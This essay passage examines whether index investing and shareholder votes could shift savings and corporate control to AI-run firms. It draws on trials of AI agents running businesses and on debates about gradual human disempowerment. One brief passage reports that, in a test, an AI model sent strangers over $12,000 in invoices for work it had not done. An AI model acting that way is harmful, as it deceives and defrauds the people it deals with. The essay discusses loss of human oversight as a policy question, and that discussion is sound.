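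In *Lobby Day*, which urges Congress to oppose the change, McRitchie (2026) warns that boards can often alter those rules without a shareholder vote. Comments closed on 20 November, and a final decision could come before the 2027 season. The SEC estimates that companies would save about $39.6 million a year, a trivial amount for companies of this size.

Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025, and only about 7% of those that reached a vote won a majority, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none went to a vote. In 2025, when SEC staff still reviewed requests to exclude proposals, four of the twelve that Amazon challenged went to a vote.

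Average support nevertheless rose to 27.9% in 2026, according to data from the voting-services company Broadridge reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). BlackRock's figures suggest that the gain came from proposals about shareholders' rights. Median support for US governance proposals rose from 20.4% to 23.6%, while median support for environmental and social proposals fell from 10.4% to 6.7%.

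### Whether votes could slow a move to AI management

Shareholder votes are unlikely to stop a company from letting AI systems make most of its management decisions. A board can usually delegate day-to-day decisions without asking shareholders, and it could do so gradually. Shareholders who objected would have to replace directors or pass a request that the board could ignore.

Shareholders could replace the board at Nvidia or Microsoft, and the votes of the three largest index fund managers might decide a close contest. At Alphabet and Meta, shareholders would need the founders' consent. Another investor would have to start the contest, because BlackRock does not nominate directors, and would have to persuade index managers that the change it opposed was bad for returns. BlackRock judges proposals by long-term financial value and says it does not direct business strategy.

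If AI management led to losses or a serious accident, index managers might help remove the directors responsible, as they did at ExxonMobil. But if profits rose, their usual policies would give them little reason to object, even if many savers disliked the change.

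## Whether indexing would move savings to firms run by AI

If AI-run firms listed their shares and earned more than other firms, index funds would automatically hold more of people's savings in them, but only after active investors had bid up their share prices. In 2026, no large listed company was known to be run by AI. Companies can also hand their management to AI without any savings moving.

### Selling AI, using AI and being run by AI

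In an AI-run firm, AI systems make most of the management decisions, such as what to sell, what to charge, whom to hire and where to invest. A firm can sell or use AI without being run by it. Nvidia sells chips for AI, and Microsoft rents out computers that run it. An insurer that sorts claims with a language model is a customer of companies like these. A company can fit more than one description. For example, Anthropic sells AI and uses it heavily in its own work, but people still run the company.

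Most of the concentration in the US stock market is in companies that sell, build or power AI. Their high share prices suggest that investors expect customers to keep paying for AI, but are not evidence that AI manages these companies or their customers.

Companies that sell AI could also perform differently from firms run by AI. If companies buy a lot of AI but keep human managers, the sellers could stay at the top of the index for decades without any savings reaching an AI-run firm. If new AI-run firms took business from today's retailers and software companies, Nvidia might sell more chips while many of its existing customers lost value.

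### AI-run companies in 2026

The companies run by AI systems in 2026 were tiny, and most lost money. In one case, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, gave an agent called Mona $21,000 and told it to make a café in Stockholm profitable. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona, which used Google's Gemini model, hired staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes failed to order bread in time. About a month after opening, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000, some of it on setup. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November. Most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days Mona cost at least as much to run as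 the café took in.

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, had better results with companies that already had customers. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses. Since Skyfall bought them, monthly revenue has risen by 127.7% at one and fallen by 3% at another, while the third is too new to judge. These are Skyfall's own figures, and they measure revenue, not profit. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, so the businesses are only partly AI-run.

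In a test that began on 30 November, Andon Labs had three of the most advanced AI models start five businesses each. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help. All 15 lost money. The table totals the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
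|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, largely because it spent so little. The test is weak evidence of whether AI can manage a company, since a person who opened an online shop with $1,000 would probably also be losing money three days later.

In a similar test, Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours they had no revenue, and one model had sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done. A listed company that behaved this way would soon face lawsuits, and their cost would reduce any money it saved through AI management.

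AI models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. A simulation leaves out much of what makes a real business hard to run, including finding customers who have never heard of the business.

None of this shows that AI-run firms earn more than firms run by people. But AI is improving quickly, so poor results in 2026 are weak evidence about 2030. Large companies may also hand over decisions one at a time, starting with pricing or purchasing, without announcing that AI runs the firm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes detecting such a shift by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems.

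### The argument in six premises

The claim that indexing would make a shift of savings to AI-run firms automatic and hard to resist depends on six premises:

1. AI-run firms earn more than other firms.
2. Investors expect this and pay more for their shares.
3. The firms list their shares and enter the main indices.
4. Their index weights rise, and new savings follow the weights.
5. Higher share prices give the firms more resources, which help them grow further.
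6. Savers cannot stop the process by selling or voting.

The first four would be enough to shift savings. The last two would make the shift feed on itself and hard to reverse.

**The premise that AI-run firms earn more** is unproven but could become true. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply, putting companies that insist on strict human oversight at a disadvantage. However, better management doesn't always raise profits, because competition can pass the savings on to customers. Suppose a firm has $100 million in sales and $90 million in costs, and AI management cuts its costs to $80 million. Its profit doubles to $20 million. If its rivals then make the same change and competition pushes prices down by 10%, sales fall to $90 million and profit returns to $10 million. The premise therefore holds only if AI-run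 firms keep an advantage that others can't copy.

Investors are likely to pay more for firms run by AI if those firms really do earn higher profits, because investors who notice early make money. Investors could also overestimate AI management and bid up firms that never earn more.

For index funds to buy AI-run firms, the firms would have to list and enter indices. None of the entry rules described earlier depends on who makes a company's decisions, but a successful AI-run firm might not need to list.

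**Index weights and savings track market value.** This is the most secure premise because it follows from the definition of a cap-weighted index. If AI-run firms disappointed investors, their weights would also fall automatically.

A higher share price gives a company more resources. The effect is small for a company that pays for its growth from profits, and larger for a young one that has to sell shares. Indexing has probably raised the largest firms' share prices modestly, so it would add only a little to what an established AI-run firm could spend.

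Savers can usually move their own money to another fund, but they mostly cannot stop companies from delegating decisions to AI. A single saver cannot do so. A large group leaving together could lower share prices, but that would raise the firms' cost of capital only slightly. Shareholder votes are also unlikely to prevent a board from delegating decisions.

The argument also depends only partly on indexing. By Sharpe's arithmetic, active investors as a group hold companies in the same proportions as index funds that cover the whole market. If AI-run firms grew to 20% of the market, they would make up 20% of active investors' combined holdings too. With indexing, however, a saver's money reaches these firms without anyone judging them on the saver's behalf, and a saver who objects has to act to get out.

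### When an AI-run firm reports higher profits

Suppose a listed AI-run firm is worth $200 billion in a US market worth $75 trillion. The firm announces that AI management will raise its yearly profit from $10 billion to $15 billion. Investors still pay 20 times earnings, so within minutes active traders bid the firm's value up to $300 billion. Its weight in a whole-market index rises from 0.27% to 0.40%.

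Index funds own 19% of the firm, so their holding has risen from $38 billion to $57 billion without a trade.

In June 2026 investors put $65 billion of new savings into US share index funds. With a monthly inflow of that size, about $260 million goes to the AI-run firm at its new weight, compared with $173 million at its old one. Either way, the funds buy just under 0.09% of its shares, the same fraction they buy of every other firm. With a multiplier between 1 and 5, the range that seemed reasonable for lasting inflows, the $260 million purchase raises the firm's value by between $0.3 billion and $1.3 billion, whereas the traders who reacted to the announcement raised it by $100 billion.

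The argument is right that savings follow the firm's success here. But it was active investors who decided that the firm deserved more capital, and they could reverse that decision the next day if the profits turned out to be false.

### When an AI-run firm stays private

If the same firm never lists, share index funds can't buy it, and it might have little reason to list. Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay on whether owning capital would keep people in control of an AI economy, points out that businesses in fast-growing new industries often need little outside money. Their founders can reinvest early profits and keep most of the ownership. A firm with few employees and no offices might need even less, but one that had to build its own data centres would need a great deal.

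Savers could still lose money. If private AI-run firms took a tenth of listed companies' profits and investors kept paying the same multiple of earnings, a $10,000 index fund holding would fall to $9,000, even though no savings had moved to the AI-run firms. The harm would come from index funds being unable to own those firms, which is almost the opposite of the original worry that indexing would move savings to them.

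Index savers are rarely cut off completely from private firms. A listed company can buy a private one or own a stake in it. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic years before it listed, so index savers indirectly owned a little of it. A private firm might also sell bonds that index funds buy.

### When every listed firm adopts AI management

Index weights depend on companies' values relative to one another. In the three-firm index from the start, A has 67.5%, B 20% and C 12.5%. If all three adopt AI management in the same year and each becomes worth 20% more, their weights stay the same. If A gains 25% while the others gain 20%, A's weight rises only to 68.4%.

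If three firms in an index all went from being run by people to being run by AI, almost no savings would move between them. An index saver would then own three firms run by AI without having bought or sold anything. Companies that sell AI would probably gain weight in the index as their customers bought more of it, but that would be a shift towards AI-linked firms, as happened between 2023 and 2026, rather than towards firms run by AI.

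People would keep some formal authority. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, requires every director to be human. But a board could still approve whatever its AI systems recommended, and would have a strong reason to if directors who overruled the systems usually got worse results.

This is the most troubling of the four cases for anyone worried about human control, and it could happen without index inflows or rising concentration. Selling index funds would not help much, because most other share funds would own the same companies. Rules on which decisions a company may delegate would address the problem more directly than changes to index funds.

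### When active investors shrink to 5% of the market

Index funds accept the prices that active investors set. Even if active investors owned only 5% of a $75 trillion market, or $3.75 trillion, they could still respond quickly to news they agreed on. If all of them decided that a $100 billion firm was worth $200 billion, none would sell for less, and its price could double with hardly any trading.

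Index funds would find it much harder to invest savers' money if there were so few active investors to buy shares from. At June's rate, index funds would take in $780 billion a year. If companies issued no new shares and prices didn't change, active investors would have to sell them more than a fifth of their holdings in a year. In 2026, investors other than US index funds held about 81% of the market, and the same purchases came to about 1.3% of their holdings. To absorb the money, prices would have to rise sharply, or companies would have to issue many more shares.

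Competition among active investors would also make up for less of any lost price response. With an active share of 5%, Haddad and colleagues' formula gives only 13%, compared with about two-thirds in their data. That share is far outside the range they studied, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the market would become fragile.

Grossman and Stiglitz's theory predicts that large pricing mistakes would normally attract people back to active investing. But if AI systems made research very cheap, a small group of AI-run funds could find most mistakes and leave too little profit to draw human analysts back. Prices might then be more accurate than they are now, even with only a tiny share of money actively managed.

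The danger is that the few remaining traders might make the same mistake. If most of them used the same AI model and it overrated firms run by AI, those firms' prices would rise and index funds would hold them at the inflated weights. Investors who saw the mistake could bet against the firms, but they would have little money relative to the mispricing. In that case AI systems would direct people's savings, and indexing would be one of the main reasons nobody else had a say.

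The market of 2026 is far from this, because most of it still doesn't follow index weights. AI trading systems also trade on someone's behalf, so a fund's owners could order theirs to avoid AI-run firms, although they would give up profits if those firms did well.

### *Gradual Disempowerment* on capital and control

A broader worry, that people could lose influence as AI replaces their work, does not depend on index funds. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to workers, who spend it on what they want. If AI replaces that work, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, and people have less money and leverage to influence them. This could happen without any AI system planning a takeover, because competition pushes each company to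 rely more on AI and investors favour the companies that grow fastest.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich for a time by owning capital. In what they call relative disempowerment, living standards stay steady or rise, but AI systems make more of the economic decisions and control more of the resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic needs because AI-driven activity outbids them for land, energy and materials.

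Index savers already earn income from companies without having much say over them, so indexing shows how ownership can separate from control. Millidge adds that existing owners' share of the economy could also shrink. The landed aristocracy owned most of Britain's capital before the Industrial Revolution, but new industrialists overtook it within a century or two. If existing owners lost 1% of their share in each round of growth, they would have about half their original share after 69 rounds, or after seven rounds if they lost 10% each time. Index funds offer limited protection because they don't hold most startups.

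But the aristocracy lost ground to other people, whereas humanity as a whole would lose ownership only if AI systems kept wealth for themselves. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that if people stop earning wages and AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. An owner can let an AI system make money without supervision and still own the proceeds. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The critique concludes that the economic argument points to a few people owning almost everything, not to everyone losing power.

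This is a good objection to the claim about ownership, but it is weaker on control. It assumes that AI managers pass profits on to owners and pursue what owners want. The critique grants that AI systems might fail to do so if they are imperfectly aligned, meaning that their aims differ somewhat from those of the people they serve. Human executives also put their own interests first at times, and shareholders rely on auditors, courts and rival managers to limit the damage. The main dispute is whether those checks would work on AI managers. The critique argues that if they did, handing decisions to AI managers could leave people better off.

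Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) expects AI to be decentralised, with many checks and balances and "plenty of human ownership". It objects that Kulveit and colleagues give no real reason to expect AI systems to collude against people. But in their account, fierce competition can push companies to reduce the role of people without any collusion. Cheap and widely available AI would make it less likely that one company dominates, but it wouldn't remove that competitive pressure.

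Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. AI's record up to 2026 gives that assumption some support, but AI systems that could do most human work better than people would still be a large step beyond the café and the online shops.

To limit the risk, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. They admit that companies would have a strong incentive to evade such rules if AI management were more profitable. A ban on AI ownership would address the fear that humans will lose ownership of capital, but it would not stop human owners from delegating all their decisions to AI.

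### Index ownership as a way to share AI profits

Index funds might also be one of the better protections ordinary people have if AI moves income from workers to shareholders. A worker who owns a broad index fund receives part of what other shareholders gain, without having to guess which companies will succeed. Savers who follow advice to avoid AI-run firms could lose wages and receive none of those firms' profits.

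The protection depends on how much people own. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of US families owned shares in 2022, counting those in funds and retirement accounts. But the Federal Reserve's wealth accounts show that in recent years the richest tenth of households have held close to 90% of the shares and mutual funds that households own, and the poorest half about 1%. If AI raised the value of these holdings, the poorest half would get roughly $1 of every $100 gained. The accounts record workplace pensions separately, and pension wealth is more evenly spread.

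A family might earn $60,000 a year in wages and hold $50,000 in an index fund. If AI tripled the value of that holding to $150,000, the family could withdraw 4%, or $6,000, a year. This would be a welcome addition to its wages, but would replace only a tenth of them if they were lost.

Index funds also preserve relative differences in wealth, because everyone in the same fund earns the same return. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that the same could happen across the whole economy if AI did all the work and gave everyone equally good investment advice. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and nobody could catch up by working or starting a business. If everyone's money grew tenfold, a saver with $10,000 would have $100,000 and one with $1 million would have $10 million, still a hundred times as much.

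Savers also miss the gains companies make before they list. Anthropic was worth almost $1.1 trillion at its offer price, even on the smaller share count given earlier. Founders, employees and private investors owned that value, apart from the stakes held by listed companies, and had put in only part of it as cash. By 3 December the shares had risen by almost half, and Nasdaq-100 funds had not yet bought them.

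Tesla, by contrast, listed when it was small, so a fund that tracked the whole market could have owned its shares for most of the 200-fold rise that S&P 500 funds missed. A 200-fold rise from Anthropic's offer price would make it worth almost three times as much as the entire US stock market. If AI companies keep listing this late, index fund savers will receive a smaller share of the gains than they did from earlier technology companies. Adding companies to indices sooner can give savers only the gains made after the listing.

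The Alignment Forum critique suggests a way to spread ownership more widely. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it in the market, and let them spend only the yearly return. Giving each of about 340 million Americans $50,000 would cost $17 trillion, more than a fifth of the value of the US stock market. A 4% return would then pay each person $2,000 a year. The investments would also need to include private companies, or they would miss the AI-run firms that never list.
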